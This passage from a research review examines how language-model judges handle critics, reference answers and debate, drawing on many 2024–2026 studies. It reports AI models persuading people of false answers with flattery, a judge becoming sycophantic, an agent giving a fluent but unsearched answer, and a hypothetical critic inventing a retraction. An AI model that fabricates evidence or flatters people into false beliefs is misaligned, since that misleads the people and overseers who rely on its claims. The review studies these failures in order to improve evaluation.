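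The reference answer helped when a question had only one right answer. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers, Kumar and colleagues measured the judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers not flagged. It was 0.645 with neither a reference nor background material, 0.852 with the background material and 0.919 with the reference answer. Some of that advantage arises because a right answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference than with the background material (88% compared with 85%).

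The news result comes from one judge model and one set of summaries, although two repeat runs gave almost the same figures. It suggests that a reference can weaken a critic's case even if it doesn't contradict anything the critic says. If the critic supports an objection with a true detail that the reference omits, the judge may think the detail is made up.

### Following a source passage

Some tests of judges require them to side with the source. ContextualJudgeBench, which Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built, has 2,000 pairs of responses to questions or requests for summaries. The judge sees a passage and two responses, and picks the better response by working through four questions in order:

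1. If one response declines to answer, does the passage really lack the information?
2. If both responses answer, which is more faithful to the passage?
3. If they are equally faithful, which is more complete?
4. If they are equally complete, which is more concise?

Xu and colleagues treat the passage as a gold standard, as a business might when it wants answers strictly from its own documents. If the passage is the misprinted brochure, and one response repeats its date while the other corrects it, the response that repeats the misprint wins on the second question, however complete or useful the correction is. A high score on this test is therefore not evidence that a judge would be fair to a critic who corrects a source, and may even be evidence that the judge would be unfair.

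A judge was marked correct only if it chose the better response in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3% overall and 84.4% when it had to pick the more faithful answer to a question. Judges sometimes chose correctly for the wrong reason. GPT-4o checked the explanations of six judges, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points when only verdicts based on the right criterion counted.

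The judges had particular trouble with pairs where the passage didn't contain the answer and the better response said so, while the worse one made something up. On these pairs o1 scored 48.4%, compared with 96.0% when the passage contained the answer and the worse response refused to answer. Skywork-70B, a model trained specifically for judging, scored 11.2% and 82.4% on the same two tasks. Xu and colleagues suspect that judges prefer responses with more substance. That would be a problem for a critic whose honest objection is that the source doesn't settle the question.

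A wrong source can also lead a judge to make false complaints. When Kumar and colleagues gave their judge passages that belonged to a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. The judge also found more of the real errors than it did with no passages (76% compared with 61%), but Kumar and colleagues attribute this to its flagging more text in general.

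However, those passages were irrelevant. A critic of the brochure faces a relevant but false passage, which is harder. The closest direct test uses false reference answers instead of false passages.

### Following the judge's own beliefs

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct reference answers to about 3,450 questions from four public datasets with false ones. Some replacements came at random from other questions with the same type of answer, while others were plausible mistakes that GPT-5 had written. Lee and colleagues kept a plausible mistake only if all thirteen of their judge models considered it wrong. Each judge then graded a true answer and a false answer that matched the false reference. The judges had instructions to grade against the reference, so they were supposed to reject the true answer and accept the false one.

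In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer under review were "Bing Russell". The judge rejected the reference, gave Shere Khan as the correct answer, and marked the answer under review incorrect.

The effect was strongest on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The table shows how often four of the judges followed the false reference instead of the facts.

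| Judge | Random: rejects true answer | Random: accepts false answer | Plausible: rejects true answer | Plausible: accepts false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 93.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 30.3% | 63.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 40.8% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% |

With random replacements, GPT-4o usually rejected both answers, apparently because the true one contradicted the reference and the false one contradicted what it had learned in training. Qwen 2.5 72B more often accepted the true answer, while GPT-5 almost always followed the reference.

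A judge's own beliefs had more influence when the false reference was absurd than when it was plausible, and when it named a famous person instead of an obscure one. They also influenced verdicts more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. On SciQ with random replacements, false references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 48.7 points. A stricter instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, but asking the model to reason step by step increased it to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which such reasoning turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all of them the model openly relied on its own knowledge.

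Two results suggest that newer reasoning models defer to the reference more. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset. A version of Qwen 3 30B that reasons at length before answering lost 13.8 points on SciQ with random replacements, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models are no better at following the reference, which fits the results for older models but not these two.

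Judges don't seem to override a reference merely because they disagree with it. Lee and colleagues also collected questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference. On these questions, judges graded about as accurately with the original reference as with their own answer in its place. They were probably less sure of these answers than of their answer about Shere Khan.

Other experiments show judges failing to use what they know. Lin and colleagues found that even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B had trouble spotting wrong answers to exam questions that they had answered correctly themselves. The correlation between answering a question correctly and judging an answer to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 reported combinations of judge and task, after controlling for whether the answer under review was right.

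When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. This only helps if the judge's answers are good. On the exam questions, it improved the verdicts of judges who had answered more than about half the questions correctly. A judge given its own wrong answer may reject a right one for not matching, just as it would with a mistaken answer key.

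Showing the judge the question may sometimes be enough to make it rely on its own beliefs. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge without background material flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw the answer alone, but 54% when it also saw the question. They suspect the question led the judge to form its own answer and grade against that. The wording of the instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the cause isn't certain.

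These findings are compatible if judges use their knowledge mainly when it comes to mind easily. A judge can reject "Bing Russell" without any work, but may have to solve a long exam question again to notice that a fluent answer is wrong. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

### When the critic is right and the source is wrong

The evidence is mixed on whether judges follow the text they are given or their prior beliefs. They tend to follow the text when they are told to, when its mistakes are plausible, and when they don't know the answer. They tend to follow their prior beliefs when the text contradicts a well-known fact, especially if they are older models that don't reason at length before answering.

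A critic, though, needs the judge to accept the correction, and a judge can distrust a false source without doing so. When Lee and colleagues chose false references at random, GPT-4o rejected most of them, yet it still rejected most of the true answers. Across all four datasets and both kinds of replacement, GPT-4o accepted the true answer in at most 14.5% of cases, and GPT-5 in at most 8.2%. A critic who corrected a false reference would probably have lost with either judge, although Qwen 2.5 72B would often have sided with the critic on science questions.

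The same deference protects the proposer when the reference is right. With the original references, both GPT-4o and GPT-5 graded more than 96% of answers correctly on every dataset, so a critic with a false objection would have had little chance of persuading them. Siding with the reference therefore prevents some unfair verdicts but causes others when the reference is wrong, which might seem a good tradeoff whenever the reference is reliable.

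Siding with a generally reliable source works less well on disputed claims than on claims overall, because critics don't choose their targets at random. Suppose a source contains 200 claims, 10 of them false, and a critic challenges 16 claims, including 8 of the false ones. A judge who always sides with the source will be right about 95% of all the claims but only half of the disputed ones, and will dismiss every valid objection. The better the critic is at finding real mistakes, the less the source's general reliability is evidence that it is right when the two disagree.

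Better instructions might help, since Lee and colleagues told their judges to follow the reference, and some of the deference was obedience to that instruction. A judge allowed to question the reference could check the critic's claim against its own knowledge. That knowledge would probably be enough to settle the date of the Eiffel Tower, but not a change of travel plans.

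## Do confident but false objections win judges over?

Confident but false objections can win judges over, especially when the judge can't check them and has no firm view of its own. A judge who tests the median program on an even-length list can ignore how the critic worded the objection. A judge who doesn't test it has only the wording to go on, and may treat features of the writing as signs that somebody has done the checking:

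| The judge notices | The judge may assume | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Certain wording ("this definitely fails") | The critic has confirmed the fault | Running the program on four numbers |
| A fluent explanation | Each step follows from the last | Tracing the code line by line |
| Length | The critic looked hard and found a lot | Testing each point separately |
| Emphasis ("CRITICAL BUG") | The fault is serious | Seeing how far off the output is |
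| An air of authority (a job title, a citation) | An expert has already checked | Opening the cited page |

These assumptions are sometimes reasonable, because a critic who has run the program will probably sound surer than one who hasn't. But language models usually sound sure either way. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models used a hedge, such as "probably", in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge is therefore some evidence of a mistake, but a judge learns very little from the absence of one. The figures imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of those without a hedge.

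### Do judges punish a careful critic?

If judges discount hedged objections, a critic who admits doubt will lose to one who hides it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judge models on answers containing phrases that express confidence or doubt. Every judge, including GPT-4o, was biased against both kinds of phrase, but more strongly against those expressing doubt. With these judges, a critic would probably do best to state the objection without adding "I'm certain" or "I think".

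*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives examples from job interviews that models graded. Llama 3.1 8B cited a lack of detail when it gave a 1 to a candidate who said "I try to take it constructively" about feedback from teammates. Llama 3.3 70B gave a 2 to a similar answer about resolving conflicts. The paper suggests that the tentative "I try to" may have hurt both candidates. But both answers do lack detail, so these examples alone don't show that hedging caused the low scores.

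People respond to hedges too, which can be useful if the hedges are on incorrect statements. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to a model's incorrect statements. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones fell only from 79% to 74%.

However, no real critic can identify exactly which of its statements are wrong. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty instead, 29 of the 42 hedged statements were wrong. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on those errors and about 18 points on correct statements, but neither change was statistically significant. Imperfect hedging may therefore lead judges to reject valid objections along with false ones.

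### Confidence inside the model

A model's wording isn't the only sign of its confidence. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for each token as they go. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, examined whether these probabilities indicate good reasoning in a debate. Their basic measure is the average log-probability of a response with T tokens:

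μ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T) / T, where ℓ_t = log p(token t, given all the text before it)

The debates were about how to grade student essays. A proposer pointed out an essay's strengths on one criterion, and a critic then challenged that reading with evidence from the essay. A third model read the exchange and chose the grade. GPT-4o-mini played both the proposer and the critic.

A separate judge, GPT-5-mini, rated how well each argument followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence, each on a scale of 1 to 3. It added up the three ratings, but gave a total of 0 to arguments with serious failures such as invented evidence.

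Confidence was a better guide to the proposer's reasoning than to the critic's. The correlation between token probabilities and the judge's ratings averaged 0.335 for the proposer and 0.177 for the critic. The probabilities also helped to detect serious failures, with an AUROC of 0.804 for the proposer and 0.634 for the critic. (AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random failure above a random non-failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

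In the middle of a response, the critic's token probabilities were about 0.05 lower than the proposer's. Keramati and colleagues think this is because a critic chooses among many possible criticisms, while a supporter's argument is more predictable. If so, low confidence may just mean an objection is unusual.

The same researchers found in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) that the opening of a response was often the most informative part. For the critic, the best predictor of the overall rating was how much the probabilities varied over the first three tokens. But they tried many measures and reported the strongest for each result, so the correlations would probably be lower on new essays.

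*The Confident Liar* reports results only for essays, where it compares confidence with another model's ratings of the reasoning. Keramati and colleagues also propose comparing confidence with correct answers in mathematics and factual questions, but they report no results for that comparison, so the paper doesn't show how often confident critics were wrong. If the rating model gives predictable prose higher ratings, that would produce some of the correlation between confidence and ratings whether or not the arguments were sound.

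### Fluent answers and missing evidence

A fluent answer can hide that its author never looked at the evidence. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes software for testing AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as searching files. The software checks which records an agent opened as well as what it wrote. The tests used the records of an invented company.

One question was whether anyone had created a page involving an employee called Jamie on the company's internal wiki on 2 March 2026. Such a page existed, but the agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replied that there was none and that a colleague, Sam, had created the relevant page. It cited a meeting and a different wiki page, and never opened the page that would have shown it was wrong.

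Two judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, read the question and the reply and gave scores of 0.90 and 0.85. Kimi praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity on that date. Flynt's software, which had the correct answer and a log of the agent's searches, scored the answer 0 and the search 0.273. The search counts for 70% of the total on questions like this, so the combined score was 0.191.

The case shows that an answer can read well whether or not its author searched properly. The judges had no access to the log or the missing page, so we can't tell whether they would have ignored the evidence. It is also a single case. The agent averaged only 0.359 on the 39 questions of this type, so mistakes were common, but Flynt gives the judges' scores for only this answer.

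A critic may object that something is missing, such as a citation or a safety test. If the judge doesn't know where the missing item would be, it needs to know where the critic looked. A log of the critic's search is better evidence of that than the critic's own account.

### Open to persuasion, but not too open

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) study how persuadable model judges are in legal decisions, extending their earlier paper *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*. They argue that a fair hearing requires a judge whose mind either side could change, but that the verdict shouldn't depend on which side has the better advocate. They don't think there is a correct amount of persuadability, and they regard how much is too much as ultimately a political question.

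They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, each for one side. Twenty judge systems then decided cases after reading one argument from each side. Some of these systems were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

If two advocates face each other n times and win m₁ and m₂ of those contests, the judge's persuadability for that pair is:

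p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so a judge who ignored their arguments would give each about half the wins, and p would be close to 0. If one advocate won 75 of 100 contests, p would be 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to over 90% of the time.

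Part of this is chance. The formula ignores which advocate is ahead, so with about 100 contests per pair, even coin tosses would give the "stronger" advocate about 54%. This makes the lower figures less impressive than they look, although Suttle and Lillis found a statistically significant effect for every judge.

A judge can also be bad despite a low score. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides to see whether the verdict changed. They also asked each judge for a verdict without any arguments, then gave it only an argument for the side it had rejected. The table shows results for four of the judges.

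| Judge | Stronger advocate wins | Verdict changes with order | Verdict changes after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 70% | 26% | 93% |

When two advocates competed, GPT-5-nano was probably choosing partly at random. It couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so the stronger advocate gained little, which made GPT-5-nano look as independent as GPT-5.1. Researchers would need to run all three tests to learn whether a judge is fair to critics.

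Presenting the opposing argument as a reply to the judge's own earlier verdict also affected how often the verdict changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% of cases instead of 11%, while GPT-5.1's rate fell from 17% to 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's increase to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. With some judges, a critic might therefore do better by replying to a provisional verdict than by making the same objection before it.

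The substance of the arguments explained some of their persuasiveness. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate model a summary of the arguments from the real case, it beat the same model without the summary in all eight comparisons, winning 51% to 68% of the time. But model judges also seemed to respond to features that people don't value. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates are an unreliable standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments.

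The effect of making more arguments depended on the judge. The side with more arguments won 59% of the time when Qwen3 8B judged, but 43% when Gemini 3 Pro did. These results don't measure how often false arguments win, because the cases had no agreed right answer.

### Does debate make verdicts steadier?

Debate can also make a judge's verdicts less stable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured stability without needing the right answers. For each of 650 questions, a judge compared every pair among six answers, then compared each pair again in the opposite order. The instability score is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagreed. A second score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, one without cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

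Feng and colleagues then tested ChatEval, in which several copies of a model debate before deciding, each playing a role such as critic, psychologist or scientist. The easy sets contained answers from six models of different ability, while the hard sets contained six answers from the same model.

| Judge model and answers | Instability without debate | Instability with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, easy | 12.9% | 33.4% |
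| Qwen3 4B, hard | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, easy | 18.0% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, hard | 64.9% | 51.8% |

Debate made verdicts less stable in three of the four tests and more stable in the other. Feng and colleagues also tried a single round, different roles and simultaneous speaking, but all these versions did worse than no debate.

When two verdicts on the same pair disagree, at least one is wrong, but consistent verdicts can also all be wrong. The debaters in ChatEval were also the judges, so the result is stronger evidence about the risks of judges deliberating among themselves than about the risks of letting judges hear from critics.

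Feng and colleagues think verdicts are unstable partly because a judge's standards shift from one pair to the next. When a judge wrote down its criteria once for each question and used them for every pair, instability fell by 16.1%. Fixed criteria might also make it harder for a persuasive critic to change the judge's standards, although this experiment didn't test that.

### When true claims have an advantage

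True claims sometimes persuade people better than false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. People answered the questions, then discussed some of them for up to five minutes with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer. As in consultancy, nobody argued the other side. The table shows how often people who had disagreed with the advisor adopted its answer.

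| People's initial view and advisor | Advisor's answer was true | Advisor's answer was false |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, GPT-4.5 (experiment 1) | 76% | 82% |
| Confident, GPT-4.5 (first questions, experiments 1 and 2) | 84% | 57% |
| Confident, GPT-5 (experiment 4) | 78% | 63% |
| Confident, human advisor (experiment 4) | 65% | 33% |

The truth had an advantage only when people were already confident. The difference for unsure people could easily be due to chance, and the difference for GPT-5 narrowly missed statistical significance. Jones and colleagues think that unsure people know too little about the subject to notice false claims. Part of the advantage may also come from people's own reasons, since advisors with a true answer always argued against someone who was wrong, while those with a false answer argued against someone who was right.

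Conversation also seems to help people tell true answers from false ones. During the first four questions of experiment 3, among people who didn't learn the correct answers afterwards, a model that conversed with them persuaded 81% when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. When the model only named an answer in a single sentence, it persuaded 25% and 32%, respectively. Requiring a critic to explain an objection may therefore expose mistakes that a bare assertion would hide.

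Being confident in a correct answer didn't fully protect people from false claims. In the last part of experiment 3, the model argued against correct answers that people had been about 95% sure of. It had already argued for the wrong answer to all four earlier questions. It changed the minds of 48% of people who hadn't learned of those mistakes and 21% of people who had.

Style may have helped the models. In experiment 4, GPT-5 won agreement 83% of the time, versus 65% for human advisors, and its messages were about four times as long. GPT-5 also differed from the human advisors in other ways, so length may not be the reason. In experiment 2, longer conversations were slightly less persuasive. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

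Even when true objections persuade judges more often than false ones, a persuasive objection may well be false. Suppose half of a critic's objections are true, and the judge is persuaded by 78% of the true ones and 63% of the false ones, the rates at which GPT-5 persuaded confident people. Of the objections that persuade the judge, 78/(78 + 63), or about 55%, would be true. If only one in five of the critic's objections were true, the figure would fall to 24%. When people were unsure, and most needed help, being persuaded was no evidence that the advisor was right.

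## How should a grader treat a claim whose author was told to disagree?

A grader should consider the critic's assigned role when deciding what to ask about its text, but not when deciding whether its claims are true. Many debate systems instruct one model to object, whatever it would otherwise conclude. When that critic writes "this answer is wrong", it is following instructions, so a grader would be mistaken to read the sentence as a sincere opinion. But any facts the critic invents are still false, even though it was told to object.

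In role-conditioned grading, the grader's criteria depend on the author's role. The grader might check whether a proposer's answer is correct and complete. For a critique, the grader might check whether the reported faults are real and whether the critic missed any.

"Role-conditioned" isn't an established term. *TRIAGE* (2026) uses it for a way of training agents in which a judge labels the purpose of each stretch of an agent's work and the reward depends on the label. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), "role conditioned generation" means having a model write from the standpoint of, say, a mother or a community leader.

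The practice also exists under other names. Elasky and colleagues studied their judges' behavior by scoring each judge's response with a "role- and class-specific questionnaire". One question was whether the judge had worked out the answer for itself.

### Three questions that one score can hide

A critic's grade may cover three separate questions:

1. Did the critic do its job?
2. Is each objection true?
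3. Does the objection matter to the verdict?

Whether a critic followed its instructions, whether its claim is true, and whether the claim is relevant can have different answers. If a critic told to find faults says that a program gives wrong results when it correctly computes a median, the critic has followed its instructions, but the claim is false. If it complains instead about a misspelled variable name, the claim may be true but has no bearing on whether the program works.

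*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) deliberately combines several questions in one reward. It trains critics for tasks with no checkable right answer. A judge reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revised draft. It first gives four diagnostic scores, for the quality of the critique, whether the writer followed it, how much the text improved, and faithfulness. It then gives a single score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward.

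The paper argues for a joint score because separate scores can give credit for the wrong thing. A vague critique would earn a high reward if the revision improved for unrelated reasons. That is a reasonable worry, but a joint score makes the critic's reward depend partly on the writer, so the critic may lose marks if the writer ignores a true objection. The diagnostic scores would show this, but training uses only the final number.

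Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, measured only whether models did their jobs. The study used TRUST, a system in which three models assess a political statement, one critically, one neutrally and one charitably. Another model, Mistral Large, then read each assessment and decided which stance it took. With critical as −1, balanced as 0 and charitable as +1, one of Dietrich's measures of drift is:

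drift = average of |stance taken − stance assigned|

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the critical role. One statement it was supposed to attack was that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a view that Dietrich says mainstream economic research supports. Gemini endorsed the statement in two of five runs, and each of those texts counted as a drift of 2, the largest possible.

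The charitable role gave a more extreme result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to look for the valid core of every statement, even if a fact-check contradicted it. It stayed charitable in all 44 texts where it rated the statement's factual argument positive, 18 of the 35 where it rated the argument neutral, and none of the 71 where it rated the argument negative. Claude made these ratings itself, so the pattern shows that its stance followed its own view of the facts, whether or not that view was correct.

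Dietrich wanted to know whether the three models provide different perspectives, so it makes sense to count every departure from a role. But the measure would be backwards as a grade for honesty, because Gemini would have scored better by attacking a claim it had good reason to accept.

### Three critics and a drug trial

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A report says that a drug cut deaths by 30%. In the trial, 12 of the 200 patients who took the drug died, compared with 17 of the 200 who didn't. Two critics have orders to argue against the report:

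- **Critic A** replies that the figures amount to a 29% cut, with a 95% confidence interval that includes no effect.
- **Critic B** replies that the journal has retracted the trial, which is false.

**Critic C** has the same instructions but reviews a different report, which also claims a cut of about 30%. The trial in that report had the same death rates but ten times as many patients. C finds no fault with the report and says so.

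Anyone can check A's objection from the four numbers:

- risk ratio = (12/200) / (17/200) = 0.706, a cut of 29%
- standard error of its logarithm = √(1/12 − 1/200 + 1/17 − 1/200) = 0.364
- 95% interval = exp(ln 0.706 ± 1.96 × 0.364) = 0.35 to 1.44

A ratio of 1 would mean the drug made no difference, so the data are compatible with anything from a 65% cut in deaths to a 44% rise. In C's trial, 120 of 2,000 patients died with the drug and 170 of 2,000 without it. The ratio is again 0.706, but the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.88. The interval excludes 1, so C is right to accept the report.

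| Grading rule | Critic A (true objection) | Critic B (false objection) | Critic C (rightly finds no fault) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the source | Loses marks | Usually loses marks | Does well |
| Role performance alone | Does well | Does well | Loses marks |
| Checking each claim | Does well | Loses marks | Does well, if the judge also checks the report |

Grading by agreement with the source report is unfair to critic A, who gives a different figure and raises doubts the report doesn't mention. Rodrigues recommends separating asserted claims from attributed ones, but that wouldn't help because A asserts the correction. Critic B might even score better than A. The report doesn't mention a retraction, so a judge who flags only contradictions could accept B's claim that there was one, although a judge who requires support for every claim would not.

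Grading critics by how well they perform their assigned role is unfair to critic C and to the author of the report that B attacks. B may outscore A because a retraction would be a much more damaging fault than a wide interval.

Checking each claim gives the right result for all three critics, provided that the grader can look up the death counts and the journal's retractions. But C made no objection to check, and a critic who never opened the report could have written the same sentence. To find out whether C examined the report, the grader needs to see what C checked or test C on other reports with known faults.

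Checking that a claim is true also doesn't establish that it's relevant. Both of A's points are true, but the difference between 29% and 30% is only rounding. A critic whose grade depended on its share of true claims could fill a critique with points like that.

The wide interval matters if the judge has to decide whether the trial shows that the drug prevents deaths, and A's objection should then win. If the judge only has to decide whether the report gives the trial's result accurately, the judge should accept the report, because deaths were about 30% lower. The objection doesn't show that the drug is useless, and if A had claimed that too, the judge should have rejected the claim.

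### What three published rubrics measure

Three rubrics from 2026 handle these questions differently, and none of them would reliably grade all three critics fairly.

Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, describe TrueMAD, a form of debate in which four copies of a model answer a question, advise each other one to one, and then revise their answers. The advice can support an answer as well as attack it. Bao and colleagues avoided fixed adversarial roles because these may lead models to challenge sound reasoning. To study the discussions, they had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, score each reply from 1 to 10 on three points:

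- **rebuttal precision:** whether the reply addresses a specific argument, locates the error, explains it and shows its effect
- **evidence independence:** whether the reply keeps or changes its position because of evidence, instead of following the others
- **novel contribution:** whether the reply adds something relevant, such as a counterexample or a concrete check

The judge is instructed to evaluate the reasoning, whatever answer it leads to. Critic A would do well on all three criteria. B might too, because a retraction is a specific, novel fault with an obvious effect, and the rubric doesn't require the judge to confirm it. C would probably score low for precision, since generic agreement earns few points, although describing a concrete check could earn some credit for novelty.

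The scores are separate from correctness, so the two can be compared. The table shows results for 200 questions about common misconceptions, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the debaters.

| Type of debate | Rebuttal precision | Evidence independence | Novel contribution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.84 | 4.49 | 3.11 | 77.9% |
| Standard, with a prompt to evaluate the other answers | 4.99 | 6.12 | 5.17 | 78.0% |
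| TrueMAD | 5.42 | 6.93 | 5.12 | 79.3% |
| TrueMAD, with varied reasoning strategies | 5.24 | 6.75 | 4.80 | 81.5% |

Prompting the debaters to evaluate each other's answers raised every score by more than a point but barely changed accuracy. The most accurate version also scored slightly lower than ordinary TrueMAD on all three measures. A high debating score is therefore not a reliable sign that the debaters reach the right answer.

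Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, grade the proposer's reply instead of the critique. Their proposer and critic, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, discussed possible biological explanations for four unexpected experimental findings. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, split each critique into separate demands and labelled what the reply did with each one:

- **answered:** it gives evidence or a reason, which may be a reason for refusing the demand
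- **conceded:** it withdraws, corrects or weakens the claim
- **partial:** it responds but leaves part of the demand unmet
- **dropped:** it ignores the demand

The judge's instructions forbid it from considering which side is scientifically right. It labelled 61% of the 332 demands as conceded, 27% as answered, 9% as partial and 3% as dropped.

These figures show that the proposer seldom ignored the critic, but not that the critic was usually right. The judge would label a demand "conceded" if the proposer withdrew the drug report because of critic B's imaginary retraction, and "answered" if the proposer checked the journal and refuted the claim. Critic C would make no demands, so the judge would have nothing to label.

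Another result from the study casts some doubt on the concessions. Byun and colleagues reran the process several times from the same opening hypotheses. Without a critic, the judge found the same mechanisms every time. With one round of criticism, between 58% and 76% of the matched hypotheses differed between runs, depending on the finding. If the critics had been steering the proposer towards a single correct explanation, the results should have been more alike. But nobody knows the true explanations, and several may be reasonable.

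The study also shows how much a rubric's wording can matter. Byun and colleagues replaced the first step in a hypothesis's chain of causes, which by their definition turns the hypothesis into a different mechanism. A judge with no written criteria recognised 38% of these changes. With a full rubric it recognised 83%, and when it also had to answer three narrower questions before giving a verdict, it recognised 96%. The judge wasn't grading critiques, but the result is a reason to try separate questions when grading them too.

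### When the judge can decline to pick a winner

The third rubric has an "unresolved" verdict. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built it for questions with no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. After each exchange, a judge scores the logic (L) and ethics (E) of the critic (c) and the proposer (p), each from 0 to 1. The weights w_L and w_E add up to 1, and the total scores are:

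- S_c = w_L × L_c + w_E × E_c
- S_p = w_L × L_p + w_E × E_p

The verdict depends on a threshold τ, also between 0 and 1:

- if S_c − S_p ≥ τ, the critique is valid
- if S_p − S_c ≥ τ, the rebuttal is valid
- otherwise, the exchange is unresolved

Suppose the critic scores 0.9 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, the proposer scores 0.6 and 0.8, and τ is 0.2. If only logic counts, the critic leads by 0.3 and wins. If logic and ethics count equally, the averages are 0.65 and 0.70, a gap smaller than τ, so the exchange is unresolved. If only ethics counts, the proposer wins by 0.4.

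Giovannelli and Kent saw a similar reversal in debates about free will, with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. A debater arguing as an empiricist did better than one arguing as a supernaturalist when the judge scored logic alone or logic and ethics together. The supernaturalist did better when the judge scored only ethics, although the arguments were similar. That may be acceptable for free will, but a verdict on whether a journal has retracted a trial shouldn't depend on the judge's ethics.

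An unresolved verdict would suit critic B's claim if the judge had no access to the journal, because a judge who had to pick a side could only guess. However, the threshold applies to the gap between the two arguments, and that gap is a poor measure of what the judge knows. Two excellent arguments produce an unresolved verdict, and so do two terrible ones. B could also win outright by defending the false claim of a retraction much better than the proposer denied it, since the logic scale covers the quality of the reasoning but not the truth of the premises.

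An unresolved verdict also disadvantages the proposer, who must add a new uncertainty to its stated position. This doesn't directly lower the proposer's score, but opponents attack important uncertainties first in later rounds. A critic with many uncheckable objections could therefore weaken a sound position without winning any exchange. One remedy would be to allow the verdict only when the judge can name the missing evidence, such as the journal's list of retractions.

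None of the three rubrics appears to have been checked against human labels. The closest check is in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), where a Gemini model labelled how far each reply agreed with another debater's contribution. One author reviewed 50 of these labels and agreed with 43 (a kappa of 0.80). This is some evidence that a model can recognise disagreement, which is easier than deciding whether the disagreement is justified.

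### Should the judge know that the critic had to disagree?

A judge who doesn't know the critic's role may treat one-sidedness as a flaw. In the essay debates that Keramati and colleagues ran, the critic had instructions to focus exclusively on critical analysis, so a judge who marked it down for ignoring the essay's strengths would be penalizing it for following those instructions.

Knowing the critic's role also helps the judge decide how much the objection itself counts as evidence, apart from its reasoning. The critic in the earlier example objected to 16 of 20 wrong answers and 14 of 80 right ones, so an objection from this critic raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 20% to 53% before the judge reads any of the reasoning. If the critic has to object to every answer, an objection leaves the chance at 20%, and only its content is informative.

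On the other hand, a judge who knows the role may excuse falsehoods. It might let critic B's retraction pass as the sort of thing opponents always claim. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) instructs one debater model to always argue "yes" to a legal question and the other to always argue "no", but sensibly forbids both from fabricating facts. The role therefore permits only a one-sided position, although a critic whose training rewards winning may break the rule.

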